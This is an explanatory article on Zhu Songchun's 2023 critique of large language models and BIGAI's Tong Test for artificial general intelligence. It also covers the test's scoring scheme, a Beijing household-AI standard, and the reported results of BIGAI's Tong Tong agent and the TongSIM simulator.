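# Zhu Songchun's 2023 critique of large language models and the Tong Test for artificial general intelligence

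## What Zhu Songchun claimed in 2023 and how it can be checked

Zhu Songchun (Song-Chun Zhu in English publications) is a Chinese computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and is dean of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at Peking University. He made his name in computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with getting machines to understand images. According to VnExpress' *‘I have to do it’*, he took his doctorate at Harvard in 1996 and joined the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2002. He was an early believer in large datasets. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), which reproduces a feature that ran in *Science* with BIGAI's support, credits him with the world's first large collection of annotated images, from 2005. The Guardian reported in a September 2025 profile that he moved back to China in August 2020, after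 28 years in the United States, and that the move astonished his colleagues.

BIGAI opened later in 2020 with state backing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that follows Chinese technology, found in a May 2023 study that BIGAI had chosen not to compete in building very large language models, and that it had recruited about 30 scientists with degrees from leading American and British universities. Zhu had told state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War programme of nuclear weapons and space launches. So when he criticised language models in 2023, he was also defending a choice he had already made. His criticism shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but his stake in it makes it important to establish exactly what he predicted.

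### Language models, scaling and AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more probable. In 2023, Zhu and his colleagues were writing about ChatGPT and GPT-4, both from the American company OpenAI. Later LLMs also learn from images, tool use and tasks with checkable answers, which makes his claims harder to judge.

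Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters, more training data and more computation. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a second CSET study, describes the "scaling law" as a rule of thumb that a network's power grows with those three quantities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the breadth of human ability, but Zhu asks for more than breadth.

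### Small data, big task

Zhu calls his alternative "small data, big task". A face recogniser is an example of the opposite, "big data, small task". Engineers collect a huge set of labelled photographs, define a single measure of error and train a network to match faces to names, which is all it can do.

His favourite example of small data and a big task is a crow that researchers filmed in a Japanese city. The crow could not crack nuts by dropping them, but it found that cars would crush them on the road, and then that cars sometimes stop near traffic lights. It began dropping nuts from a wire above a pedestrian crossing and walking out to eat them when the lights stopped the traffic. It learned this without labelled examples, and one bad mistake would have killed it.

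Zhu was using the slogan in print by 2017, in a long article in Chinese where he says he had been urging the idea for years. According to the lecture slides *小时浅谈人工智能*, he turned to it in 2010, but the slides date from August 2022, so 2017 is the safer date. In 2017 he was criticising face recognisers and the chatbots of the day, which he compared to parrots.

The slogan "big data, small task" fits those targets better than it fits LLMs. Hannas and colleagues apply it to LLMs because the training task, predicting the next word, is so simple. But a network trained on a simple task may be able to do many things. GPT-4 could translate, summarise and write code, well or badly, and no face recogniser can do any of these. "Small task" is true of how LLMs are trained, but applying it to their abilities requires evidence.

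Zhu's tone in 2023 depended on the audience. *Small Data for Big Tasks* (Zhu, 2023), the abstract of a keynote for a workshop at the medical-imaging conference MICCAI, does not mention language models. In it, Zhu calls for a shift to the paradigm named in the title in order to reach human-level general intelligence. He also calls for a "Comprehensive Cognitive Architecture" (roughly, a designed plan of how a mind's parts work together) and a changing environment with physical and social interactions.

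He was harsher in a Chinese article that the news site ScienceNet published on 12 September 2023. In the translation by Hannas and colleagues, he writes that large models "do not have human cognitive and reasoning capabilities" and lack human emotions and values. He says a general AI must handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance, generate its own tasks, and be driven by values, whereas today's models are driven by data. He also treats values as the basis of trust. In his view, people trust one another because they recognise shared values, and they will not trust a machine on ability alone.

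His bluntest statement, that enlarging existing models cannot achieve general AI, is harder to date because Hannas and colleagues cite two articles for it in one footnote, the one from September 2023 and another from July 2024. The same footnote covers his list of reasons, which include that LLMs have no cognitive architecture and lack causal and mathematical reasoning.

Other Chinese scientists, including some who build LLMs, shared the doubts. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who founded the model developer Zhipu, thought that scaling still had a long way to go but that human-level AI would need models "embodied in the world".

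### The argument of *Brain in a Vat*

Zhu's fullest 2023 critique of large language models is *Brain in a Vat*, a July paper he wrote with two BIGAI colleagues (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023). It argues against Microsoft researchers' claim, made that spring, that GPT-4 showed "sparks of artificial general intelligence". Much of the paper reviews test scores. The philosophical part starts from a thought experiment.

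The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined people whose brains float in vats while a supercomputer feeds their nerves the signals of an ordinary life. He argued that when such a brain says "I am a brain in a vat", its word "vat" does not stand for real vats, because nothing has connected the word with one. The brain lacks grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. Ma and colleagues argue that an LLM is in the same position because its makers build it from statistical patterns among words. They conclude both that the model cannot connect its symbols with real things and that its output stays confined within its training data.

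They add a worry from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written only in that language goes round in circles, because every definition leads to more unknown words. (As an illustration they let two GPT-4 sessions talk to each other until the conversation sank into mutual thanks.)

They say action is the way out of the circle, and they take their motto from Wang Yangming, the Neo-Confucian philosopher who held that people who know but do not act do not yet know. A baby, for example, can't learn what a cup is from shape alone, since bowls are also small and round and some teacups have no handle. A cup is a cup largely because of what people do with it, and the baby learns this by feeling its weight and the heat of the drink, and by no longer being thirsty. Pictures and captions leave out most of this information.

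Their other example comes from the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel, who in 2000 gave children a machine that flashes and makes a sound when a certain kind of object, a "Blicket", is placed on it. If objects A and B together set it off, a child who only watches cannot tell whether A, B or both are Blickets, but a child allowed to play can put A on alone. If nothing happens, B is the Blicket. If the machine flashes, A is a Blicket, and trying B alone shows whether B is one too. Children who experimented did better afterwards, notably on questions about what would happen if an object were added or removed. In a simulated version that Xu and colleagues built in 2022, learning methods, some of them based entirely on LLMs, did much worse than a crude search.

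From here Ma and colleagues move to what AGI would have to be. They ascribe four traits to it.

1. It can perform unlimited tasks. They mean open-ended competence in a changing physical and social world, and say explicitly that they do not mean omnipotence.
2. It generates new tasks for itself in a given context.
3. A value system drives it and gives it a reason to generate one task and not another.
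4. It has a world model, an internal representation of objects, physical laws and social norms that guides what it does.

They use a box of Lego to explain the roles of the world model and the value system. The world model contains the bricks and the ways they fit together. The value system determines which of the possible things to build, such as a castle, and the agent then has to keep setting itself small tasks, such as fetching the next brick.

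### From meaning to ability

Putnam's argument is about reference, or what words stand for, and not about what the brains can do. The people in the vats plan, reason and learn from their mistakes as well as anyone, and a mathematician among them could prove a theorem. If anything, the story describes ability without grounding, so it cannot show that ability requires grounding.

Ma and colleagues want agents to learn in a realistic simulated world, but the thought experiment raises a problem for this remedy too. The vat-dwellers act and the computer responds to every action, yet Putnam denies that their words refer to real vats. On his account, an agent that learned the word "cup" in a simulation would seem to be talking about simulated cups. An LLM at least learns from text by people who have held real cups, and we usually accept that people can refer to things they know only through other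 people's words, such as quarks. Whether a machine can do the same is an open question, but the thought experiment does not obviously favour the simulated agent.

In *人工智能大飞跃背景下的语言学理论思考* (2023), the linguist Yuan Yulin, of the University of Macau and Peking University, argued that effective use of language has to be embodied and grounded, and that existing LLMs could not serve as the interface through which people talk to robots. Yuan took the opposing side in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么* (2025), using sentences with the words "table" and "hungry" to argue that text records enough about how people handle objects and feel sensations for a model to build an approximate world model, and that LLMs can therefore still lead to AGI.

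Ma and colleagues can get from a claim about meaning to one about ability only by also assuming that a system that has never acted on things cannot cope with anything its training text did not cover. This assumption is empirical, and their two examples support it unevenly. What text leaves out about cups matters much more to a robot pouring tea than to a program answering questions about tea. They concede that an LLM can explain how to use a cup as a plant pot, but say it fails with concepts that are new to it.

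The Blicket machine is better evidence, but it supports only the view that learning takes interaction, and leaves open whether it takes a body. In Xu's version the agent has virtually no body and merely selects which objects to place on the machine. The task is to choose informative experiments and learn from the results, which a good enough model can do by typing its choices and receiving the outcomes as text. Ma and colleagues know of LLM systems that work this way, but they attribute the successes to how much the internet already contains about the subject. They report that the models did no better than chance with Blickets, though this is a finding about the models of the time.

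### Four claims

Part of Zhu's case is true by definition. If an AGI must set its own tasks out of its own values, a chatbot that waits for a prompt is not one, whatever its exam results. Ma and colleagues defend the demand for unlimited tasks by arguing that any threshold would be arbitrary, since an agent that is not general after N tasks will not become so at task N+1. The same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. Taken strictly, it also means that no finite test could certify any agent, including BIGAI's. A tester can only draw unfamiliar tasks from a very large supply, which is roughly how the Tong Test is meant to work.

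With the definitional part set aside, Zhu's position comes down to four claims.

Claim 1 is that the language models of 2023 were not AGI. This follows almost immediately from Zhu's definition of AGI. On the ordinary definition, it is a factual claim about GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Failures at things most adults can do would support it, and matching people across the board would count against it. Even the Microsoft researchers spoke only of "sparks", so Zhu earns little credit for being right, and the claim implies nothing about later models.

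Claim 2, about ability, is that models that learn from the statistics of text cannot reason reliably about causes, abstractions and new situations. It is the easiest of the four to refute, because of the word "cannot". Consistent success on problems newer than the training data would count against it. Errors that persist across generations of models would count for it, especially when testers keep a problem's logic but replace its familiar words with arbitrary symbols. A model that was also trained on tasks with checkable answers has learned from more than the statistics of text, so its success would not strictly refute the claim. If that model had no body, though, its success would suggest that reliable reasoning does not require one.

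Claim 3, about the route, is that more parameters, data and computation will not produce AGI by themselves. Whether the claim holds depends largely on how "by themselves" is read. A defender of Zhu could call every new training method a departure from scaling, and a critic could call it more of the same. It is probably fairest to judge the claim by what developers had to add. If they got most of the way to AGI with the same kind of network and further rounds of training, his warning has little practical importance. It has more if progress stalled until someone supplied a designed architecture, built-in values or long practice in a physical or simulated world. The result also depends on how AGI is defined, since a model could match human ability in every area and still set itself no tasks.

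Claim 4 is that agents with a designed cognitive architecture and values, learning from little data by acting in a world, are the better route to AGI. It does not follow from the other three claims, since LLMs and Zhu's agents could both fail. Only a comparison can test it. The best evidence for it would be an agent of BIGAI's kind that beats LLM-based agents at open-ended tasks, on far less data, in an environment that neither side had tuned for its own system. A lasting lead for the LLM-based agents would count against it, and so would finding that BIGAI's agents rely on an LLM for the hard parts. The comparison also has to account for what an agent has without learning it. Zhu granted in 2017 that the crow began life with a brain shaped by evolution, and a designer likewise builds things into an agent's architecture that it would otherwise have to learn.

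## How the Tong Test is run and scored

The Tong Test is BIGAI's proposal for measuring how close an agent has come to AGI ("tong" is the Chinese character for "general"). Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) describe it in *The Tong Test*, which the journal *Engineering* published online in 2023 and in print the next year. Zhu is the last of the ten authors. The paper is a perspective article, meaning it argues for an idea, and it reports no scores for any machine or person. BIGAI had built some parts of the test by then, but the test as a whole was still a plan.

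### Five features of AGI

A conventional AI system generalises if it can handle data it has not seen, such as a new photograph of a cat. Peng and colleagues want AGI to generalise to new tasks, and they think testers can only check this in an environment with "dynamic embodied physical and social interactions" (DEPSI). Such an environment keeps changing, the agent has a body, and both objects and other agents respond to its actions. Their running example is a household, where a robot might come across a crying baby on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill next to a spilled cup of coffee.

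The Tong Test checks for five features: infinite tasks, self-driven task generation, value alignment, causal understanding and embodiment. The first three largely repeat the traits in *Brain in a Vat*.

Peng and colleagues use "value" to mean a lasting preference that carries over from task to task, such as a liking for tidiness or cooperation. In reinforcement learning, the term has a different technical sense, the reward an agent can expect from a given state. They would give an AGI the same basic kinds of value that psychologists such as Abraham Maslow described in people, and let it learn the details from human feedback. They also want to restrain it with separate systems that these values do not drive.

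Causal understanding links values to behaviour. For example, hunger gives a monkey the task of getting bananas. Physics rules out most ways of doing this, such as jumping two metres to reach them, so the monkey climbs the tree.

The case for embodiment is weaker. Peng and colleagues argue that AGI should serve people and must therefore take part in human life, in a physical or virtual body. This is a reason to want embodied agents, but it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body. Later versions of the definition omit the requirement. *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Peng, He and colleagues in a Chinese psychology journal, lists only infinite tasks, autonomous task generation and value-driven decisions. *TongTest*, a book about the framework by Zhu and Peng, also lists "three core features". The test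 still takes place in a simulated world, so a system without a body needs help to enter it.

### From a task to a scene

Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ is a set of states of the world:

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, 2, …, k}

Here s is a complete state of the simulated world. Each function f_i picks out one feature of it, such as the distance between two objects, and t_i is the value that feature must have. So φ contains every state in which the k chosen features have their required values. The Tong Test uses sets because a complicated world is never in exactly the same state twice.

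The paper's simplest example is filling a cup. For illustration, two features could be the amount of water in the cup and the cup's location. The task then starts in any state where the cup is on the table with 0 ml of water in it, and ends in any state where the cup is on the table with 250 ml in it. Other features, such as the colour of the curtains, can vary.

The features can also be social, describing agents' beliefs as probabilities. A task might start with a grandmother who thinks her glasses are most probably in the kitchen, and end with her thinking they are in the bedroom, where they are. The agent has to change her belief but need not move anything. Peng and colleagues measure a task's complexity by how much of the physical and social state the agent has to manipulate. Pressing a button is among the simplest tasks, and making a tool for use in another task is much harder.

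The definition leaves out how the agent gets from the starting state to the target state. An agent that fills the cup but floods the kitchen has completed the task, unless the tester included a dry floor in the target. The definition also works poorly when the agent should refrain from acting. Peng and colleagues ask whether an AGI would give sharp scissors to a small child who wants to play with them. If the right response is to leave the scissors where they are, the starting and target states may hardly differ, and an agent that is switched off would pass.

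To produce tasks in bulk, the platform represents a scene as a parse graph, which breaks the scene into parts and records their spatial, temporal and causal relations. For example, a kitchen contains a table, the table supports a cup, and a tap can fill the cup. The parts have fluents, which are properties that change over time, such as how full the cup is. All the possible values of the fluents make up a "fluent space". The generator picks one point in this space as the start and another as the goal, then builds a three-dimensional room to match. It can also break a task into subtasks by sampling from the graph.

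Peng and colleagues say this allows infinite task generation, and criticise earlier simulators for lacking it. They are right in one sense, because fluents such as position are continuous, so moving the cup by a millimetre gives a new task. But the number of different skills the tasks require is what matters, and this depends on the objects and relations that BIGAI's designers have put into the library. A library of kitchens, for example, cannot generate a task about preparing a tax return.

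### Six numbers

The score has two parts. U covers the agent's abilities and its grasp of physical and social rules, and V covers the values that drive its behaviour.

U has five dimensions: vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. Each has five levels of increasing difficulty, based on infant developmental milestones, expert judgement and how AI has progressed. An agent's level in a dimension is the highest level of task it can complete.

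V also has five levels, which run from physiological and survival needs, through emotional and social values, to the values of a group. To find the agent's level, the tester puts it in a scene without giving it a goal and watches which tasks it sets itself. In the paper's example, a cup stands close to the edge of a table. If the agent moves the cup to a safer place unprompted, this counts as evidence that the agent values safety.

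The result is a vector of six numbers, five for ability and one for values. Peng and colleagues give the example of cleaning a table, which might require vision at level 2, motor skills at level 3, cognition and reasoning at level 3, and values at level 2. They give no levels for language or learning and do not score any agents. The two agents in this table are invented.

| Dimension | Cleaning a table (the paper's example) | Agent A (invented) | Agent B (invented) |
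|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Language | – | 4 | 2 |
| Cognition and reasoning | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Motor skills | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Learning | – | 2 | 3 |
| Values | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose Agent A cleans the table. This puts it at level 2 or above in vision and values, and at level 3 or above in motor skills and reasoning. It then finds a half-hidden key (which the tester has rated vision level 4), follows a long spoken instruction (language level 4) and learns to use an unfamiliar appliance (learning level 2). It also moves the cup from the edge. But it ignores a crying baby, failing a task rated values level 3, so it stays at level 2 for values. If it also fails harder tasks in reasoning and motor skills, it stays at level 3 in both, and its vector is (4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2).

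Agent A is ahead of Agent B in vision and language but behind in motor skills, learning and values, so neither is clearly better. Both average exactly 3, but averaging treats one step up in vision as worth the same as one step up in values, and nothing in the paper supports this. Wang (2022) points out in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that a comparison can be partial, so that some pairs have no order. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel took a similar view in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023). He found the test "fairly reasonable" as a test of "human-capable AGI". He considered such tests useful tools, but thought that no single test could settle whether a system is an AGI, because general intelligence, unlike temperature, is not a precisely defined quantity.

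A bigger gap is that Peng and colleagues don't set a pass mark. They don't say which vector would make an agent an AGI, or whether it would need level 5 throughout. They also don't say how reliably an agent must complete a task to be credited with that task's level. If only the highest level completed counts, an agent that cleans the table once in ten attempts might get the same score as one that never fails.

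Failures are also hard to interpret. If an agent does not clean the table, the tester knows it fell short on at least one of four demands, but not which. The Tong Test paper proposes examining each dimension separately before combining them, which should help, although few household tasks use only one ability.

### Objections to the design

Peng and colleagues use the N + 1 argument from *Brain in a Vat* against fixed benchmarks, though it rules out their own test too. They respond that nobody can run infinitely many tasks, so they would test a finite number that represent different combinations of abilities and values.

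Six dimensions with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Many will not correspond to a sensible task, but testing even a small fraction of them would take many scenes. Random sampling would need fewer. If an agent passes 300 randomly drawn tasks without a failure, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1 in 100 tasks from the same generator. This result does not cover tasks the generator cannot produce. If the Tong Test relies on sampling, it treats a finite set of tasks as evidence of generality, as a fixed benchmark does, so its real advantage is that the tasks are new.

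They require the platform to regenerate the scenes for every test so that agents can't memorise them, but they also say that the test scenes can serve as training scenes. An agent that has trained for months on BIGAI's generator will have learned its furniture, physics and typical problems, even if it has never seen a particular room. An LLM-based agent from outside would be at a disadvantage, so the platform lacks the neutrality that Claim 4 requires.

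People can join some scenes through virtual reality, which makes the test less predictable. But two agents that meet different people have not taken quite the same test. Peng and colleagues object to the Turing test partly because its result depends on the judge, and the result of these scenes would also depend, to some extent, on which people the agent met.

The adapter causes a different problem. If a model lacks an ability that the test requires, the platform supplies it from a built-in library of other models. No chatbot could take the test without something like this, but if the library supplies vision, the vision score may partly reflect the library rather than the model being tested. According to the full Chinese text of the 2026 article, the researchers gave each language model an instruction, a first-person image, a written description of the objects in the scene and a list of actions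 it could call. The model replied with words and a sequence of actions. The written description replaced part of the need for vision, and the callable actions replaced most of the need for motor skill. Yet the researchers say that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had shortcomings in "motor coordination". Because the model only named actions, the cause might instead have been poor planning or a poor interface. Running the same adapter with a very simple planner in place of the model would show how much of a score comes from the adapter.

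Values are the hardest part to measure. An agent trained in thousands of tidy rooms might move the cup only because cups usually stand in the middle of tables. If the agent leaves the cup alone, it may not have seen the cup or realised that it could fall, which would reflect a lack of ability rather than its values.

A tester could partly separate these explanations. Telling the agent to move the cup would show whether it can. Swapping the glass for a plastic cup, or seating a toddler under the table, would change the danger but leave the layout much the same. An agent that cares about safety should respond to the change, while one with a simple habit should not. Peng and colleagues do not describe controls like these, though new scenes make a memorised routine less likely to work. They also accept values that an agent has only implicitly, for example through training on human preferences.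 They could therefore reply that a habit flexible enough to work in all these variations is a value. That seems reasonable, but they would then have to say the same of an LLM that passed.

Even with fixed values, an agent may act differently when its condition changes. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in BIGAI's household simulator that combines five personas, each with its own value weights, with two starting conditions such as "rested and full" and "exhausted and hungry". The experimenters chose the weights, so they know which values the behaviour should reflect, whereas someone testing an unfamiliar agent has to infer its values from behaviour alone.

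### How testers have scored agents since

Peng, He and colleagues turned part of the design into a working test. They asked parents to rate 124 behaviours in children aged three to six, on a scale from −2 (cannot do it at all) to 2 (fully able), and received 333 usable questionnaires. One item asked whether the child would warn a parent who was carrying books towards a puddle. The researchers used the answers to pick tasks typical of each age, then built eight tasks in a simulated home, including packing a suitcase, doing a jigsaw and choosing a present. They scored each attempt by hand from 0 to 10, and ten attempts added up to a mark out of 100. (The English abstract gives 10 to 15 attempts, but the Chinese text fixes the number at ten.)

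The researchers want to find a machine's "cognitive age", but two of their choices make that figure hard to trust. They removed tasks that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten, because they thought these reveal nothing about a machine's stage of development. This biases a machine's age downwards, because it gets no credit for many of the things it does better than a child. The children's results also come mainly from their parents' judgement, whereas the models had to perform in a simulator. The researchers acknowledge this difference and suggest observing children directly. They also acknowledge that they did not assess how reliable their scoring was. Because the agents receive instructions, the eight tasks do not test values in the way the original design intended.

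BIGAI's *General Testing* still lists the six dimensions, with separate tests for generalisation, autonomy and values. But the ranking on BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* gives a percentage for each of the eight tasks and an average, rather than a vector.

A local standard for household AI, Beijing's DB11/T 2520 (2026), contains the most exact scoring rules so far. BIGAI heads the list of drafting organisations, and Peng and Zhu are among the drafters. The standard came into force on 1 September 2026. Its score for task generalisation is

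μ − λσ

where μ is the agent's mean accuracy across the types of task, σ is the standard deviation (how much its accuracy varies between them), and λ sets the penalty for unevenness, with a recommended value between 0.5 and 2. Accuracy includes correctly ignoring irrelevant tasks, which goes some way towards rewarding restraint.

Under this formula, an agent's result can fall when it improves at a task. In the standard's own example, an unnamed model scores 55, 40, 30, 29, 33, 13, 24 and 15 per cent on eight tasks. The mean is 29.9 and the standard deviation 12.7, so with λ = 1 the result is 17.2 per cent, or 0.172. If the model's best score rose from 55 to 65 and the others stayed the same, the mean would rise, but the standard deviation would rise by more, and the result would fall to 0.158.

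The standard scores self-generated tasks as αR + (1 − α)C, with α normally 0.5. C is the share of task types that the agent completes, and R measures how relevant its chosen tasks are. To calculate R, the tester draws up a weighted list of household needs, such as cleaning and safety, and a language model turns each need and each of the agent's tasks into a string of numbers that represents its meaning. R is the average weighted similarity between the needs and the tasks. This makes autonomy measurable, but it rewards the agent for choosing tasks that match the tester's list. An agent that noticed a danger missing from the list could lose marks for it. Because the similarity is averaged over the whole list, a vague task such as "do the housework" may also score higher than a precise one that meets a single need perfectly. The standard does not set a pass mark.

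### Other definitions and tests

In the Turing test, a machine passes if a person who exchanges text with it cannot tell it from a human. Peng and colleagues object that the result depends on the judge, that the test gives only a pass or a fail, that chatbots have passed it by using tricks, and that it covers only language. These objections are fair, but the Turing test has one strength that they want their own test to share. Judges can ask anything they like, so nobody has to build the range of possible questions in advance.

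*Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, reviews nine earlier definitions and then sorts systems by how general they are and how well they perform cognitive tasks (*AGI Defined*). The team called the large multimodal models of the time "emerging AGI", while Peng and colleagues said that LLMs of much the same generation did not deserve the label AGI. The two groups could agree on every test result and still disagree about Claim 1, because Morris's group does not require an AGI to have values that lead it to set its own tasks.

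The disagreement over definitions has outlasted those models. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business and technology site, contrasts four incompatible definitions of AGI. OpenAI's is based on economic value, the AI researcher François Chollet's on efficient learning, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on speeding up research.

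*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, sets an explicit threshold for AGI, which the Tong Test lacks. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of tests psychologists give to people, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. It does not test whether a system would do anything unprompted. BIGAI's working version of the Tong Test compares machines with children aged three to six. A system could therefore score close to 100 per cent on the adult scale and still fail to tidy a simulated bedroom.

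## What BIGAI has built and measured since 2023

Only working agents can settle Claim 4, Zhu's view that designed agents are the better route to AGI. BIGAI's main candidate is Tong Tong, a simulated girl who looks three or four and acts in a virtual world. BIGAI calls it the world's first AGI agent. In *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview with Zhu for Tencent's technology news service, 晓静 (2026) uses the more modest term "prototype".

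### The CUV framework

Zhu and his colleagues describe any agent, including Tong Tong, by its cognitive architecture (C), abilities (U) and values (V). The agent reasons, learns and decides through C, and the Tong Test scores U and V. They represent the agent as a point in "CUV space" that moves as the agent learns.

In the Tong Test's crying baby example, U includes knowing that the baby probably needs something and being able to walk over and pick it up. V includes caring whether the baby is all right. C is whatever turns U and V into a decision to go to the baby.

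Zhu considers C very important. He told 晓静 that different species have different architectures, and that no amount of data or training can take an animal beyond the limits of its architecture. He also thinks an explicit architecture is safer. In the *Science* feature that BIGAI reproduces, he argues that people can control an agent better if they understand how it works. He proposes widening an agent's permitted abilities and values step by step, much as engineers first keep a robot in a cage.

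None of this gives much support to Claim 4. An agent built on an LLM has an architecture, abilities and at least implicit values, so it has a place in CUV space too. As BIGAI has publicly presented it, the framework is closer to a vocabulary for describing agents. It would support Zhu's route if it predicted which architectures reach general intelligence on less data and someone checked the prediction.

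### Tong Tong's versions and ages

BIGAI has raised the age it claims for Tong Tong's abilities once. The state newspaper Global Times reported in March 2025 that version 2.0 had cognitive abilities like those of a child of five or six, up from two or three at the agent's debut the year before. Version 3.0 followed in March 2026, but in July 2026 晓静 still gave the age as five to six, for only some abilities and by the team's own measure.

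How BIGAI arrived at these ages is unclear. The closest thing to a published method is the questionnaire and eight household tasks of Peng, He and colleagues, which cover children aged three to six. The 2024 figure of two to three falls mostly below that range, so it presumably came from something else. An agent more capable than a six-year-old would still score about six on this scale. BIGAI does not appear to have published Tong Tong's scores on these tasks, and no outside group appears to have tested the agent.

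The one claim of a win over other models comes from 肖 (2026), *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*, a report for the state-run site Guangming Online. According to the report, Tong Tong came first in the world in an "authoritative evaluation" and beat GPT-5 and other leading foreign models on six of the evaluation's tasks. The report does not name the evaluation. BIGAI's own eight household tasks would fit the description. If those were the tasks, beating GPT-5 is less impressive, because GPT-5 scored under 7 out of 100 on three of them.

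The coverage in *Science* isn't independent evidence either. 晓静 mentions two 2025 reports in the journal, one on Tong Tong and one on societies of such agents. The first, "AI gets a mind of its own" (March 2025), is the sponsored feature that BIGAI reproduces, and it contains no experiment. A note disclosing support from BIGAI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence appears after the Chinese text but not after the English one.

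Most of what is known about version 3.0's abilities comes from its launch. Smartotics' *TongTong 3.0* (2026), a blog summary of a Chinese news report, lists three improvements. The agent can tell its own three-dimensional world from flat video of the real one. It can plan complex tasks, keep several going at once and change its route when its surroundings change. It is also supposed to interact better with people. These abilities are useful for a household agent, but the list includes no success rates, so it is very weak evidence of what the agent can do.

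### Tong Brain and the robot

At the same forum in March 2026, BIGAI presented Tong Brain, which 晓静 describes as the engine that connects a general agent to a physical robot. 肖 reports that it trains robots in a loop between simulation and reality, and that a BIGAI robot has won an event at the World Humanoid Robot Games.

*China Science Daily* gave the fullest account of a demonstration in its coverage of the World Robot Conference in August 2026. BIGAI showed a robot called Tong Xiaoyu, which it describes as Tong Tong's physical body. The robot gave a technical presentation and advanced the slides itself. Visitors could interrupt with questions, and after answering, it resumed where it had stopped. Its developers said they had moved Tong Tong's whole cognitive architecture, TongAI, from the simulator into the robot.

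If so, that is a real engineering achievement, but the demonstration reveals little about the architecture. Explaining prepared slides and answering questions mostly requires language, which is where LLMs are strongest, and a conventional system built around an LLM might have done the same. A better demonstration would have put the robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, given it no instructions and recorded what it chose to do.

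BIGAI's public descriptions do not make clear whether Tong Tong itself contains an LLM. 晓静 calls Zhu's approach distinct from the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all LLMs, and puts causal reasoning and values at its core, but this leaves open what handles conversation. The robot's developers said only that they had not simply combined a speech model, a vision model and a control module, and that these abilities work under one architecture. An LLM could still be one of the parts. The answer matters a good deal for Claim 4, and BIGAI could easily provide it by switching off any language model in the agent and reporting which abilities remain.

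### TongSIM and its results

BIGAI has been more open about the world it builds for agents. In December 2025 it released a simulation platform called TongSIM as open source. *TONGSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the platform and its first results. Peng, Zhu and Zhenliang Zhang, who co-wrote the Tong Test paper, also co-wrote this one. TongSIM runs on the Unreal game engine and has 115 indoor scenes, from modern flats to a medieval castle, plus a town with schools, homes, shops, medical buildings and traffic. Agents have 28 ways of interacting with thousands of objects. The simulation includes details such as power supply, so a device that is switched on but has no power does not work.

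Sun and colleagues report one benchmark in each of five categories. In the single-agent test, an agent has to find and clear paper balls scattered through several rooms. A program they trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) cleared all the balls in 60 per cent of its attempts. In its successful attempts, it used 66 per cent of the permitted steps on average. People always succeeded and used an average of 46 per cent. The program tended to get stuck among furniture and had trouble going from room to room.

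In the multi-agent test, five agents must collect supplies after a flood while avoiding drifting hazards. It takes two agents to pick up a supply. Agents that shared information during training earned an average return of 19.24 each, agents that learned separately earned 14.75, and agents that moved randomly earned −6.51.

In the third category, a simulated robot dog crosses a crowd of 30 pedestrians. A person steering it by keyboard scored 92.7 out of 100, while two conventional route planners scored 43.1 and 10.4. Sun and colleagues conclude that the planners did worse because they lack social understanding. This is plausible, but they did not test a planner with social understanding, so they can't show that adding it would close the gap.

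Language models first appear in the last two categories. For the household tasks, the researchers tested 17 multimodal models (LLMs that also take images). The interface, much like the one Peng, He and colleagues used, gave the models written scene descriptions and commands they could call. All scores are out of 100.

| Household task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Best of the 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
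| Counting objects | 48.0 | 36.0 | 54.0 (o3) |
| Selecting gifts | 68.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 (GPT-5) |
| Building blocks | 10.0 | 3.8 | 12.5 (Doubao 1.5) |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 5.1 | 6.0 | 8.0 (Grok 3) |
| Understanding buttons | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.0 (Doubao 1.5) |
| Setting tables | 26.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 (GPT-5) |
| Tidying rooms | 22.8 | 16.0 | 23.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Preparing baggage | 12.4 | 9.5 | 12.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
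| Mean | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest mean score, and Llama 3.2 had the lowest, at 2.8. Sun and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models' architectures and training are not good enough for embodied tasks.

They may be right about the models of 2025, but the scores give reason for caution. On the jigsaw, all 17 models scored between 4.5 and 8, and Qwen-VL-plus, the second-worst model overall, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.7 to 5.1. If strong and weak models do about equally badly on a task, it may be measuring something they share, such as a clumsy set of commands. Even taking the best score on each task would raise the mean only to 26.6. Having adults do the eight tasks through the same commands and descriptions would test this. Sun and colleagues report human results for the paper balls and the crowd, but none for the household tasks.

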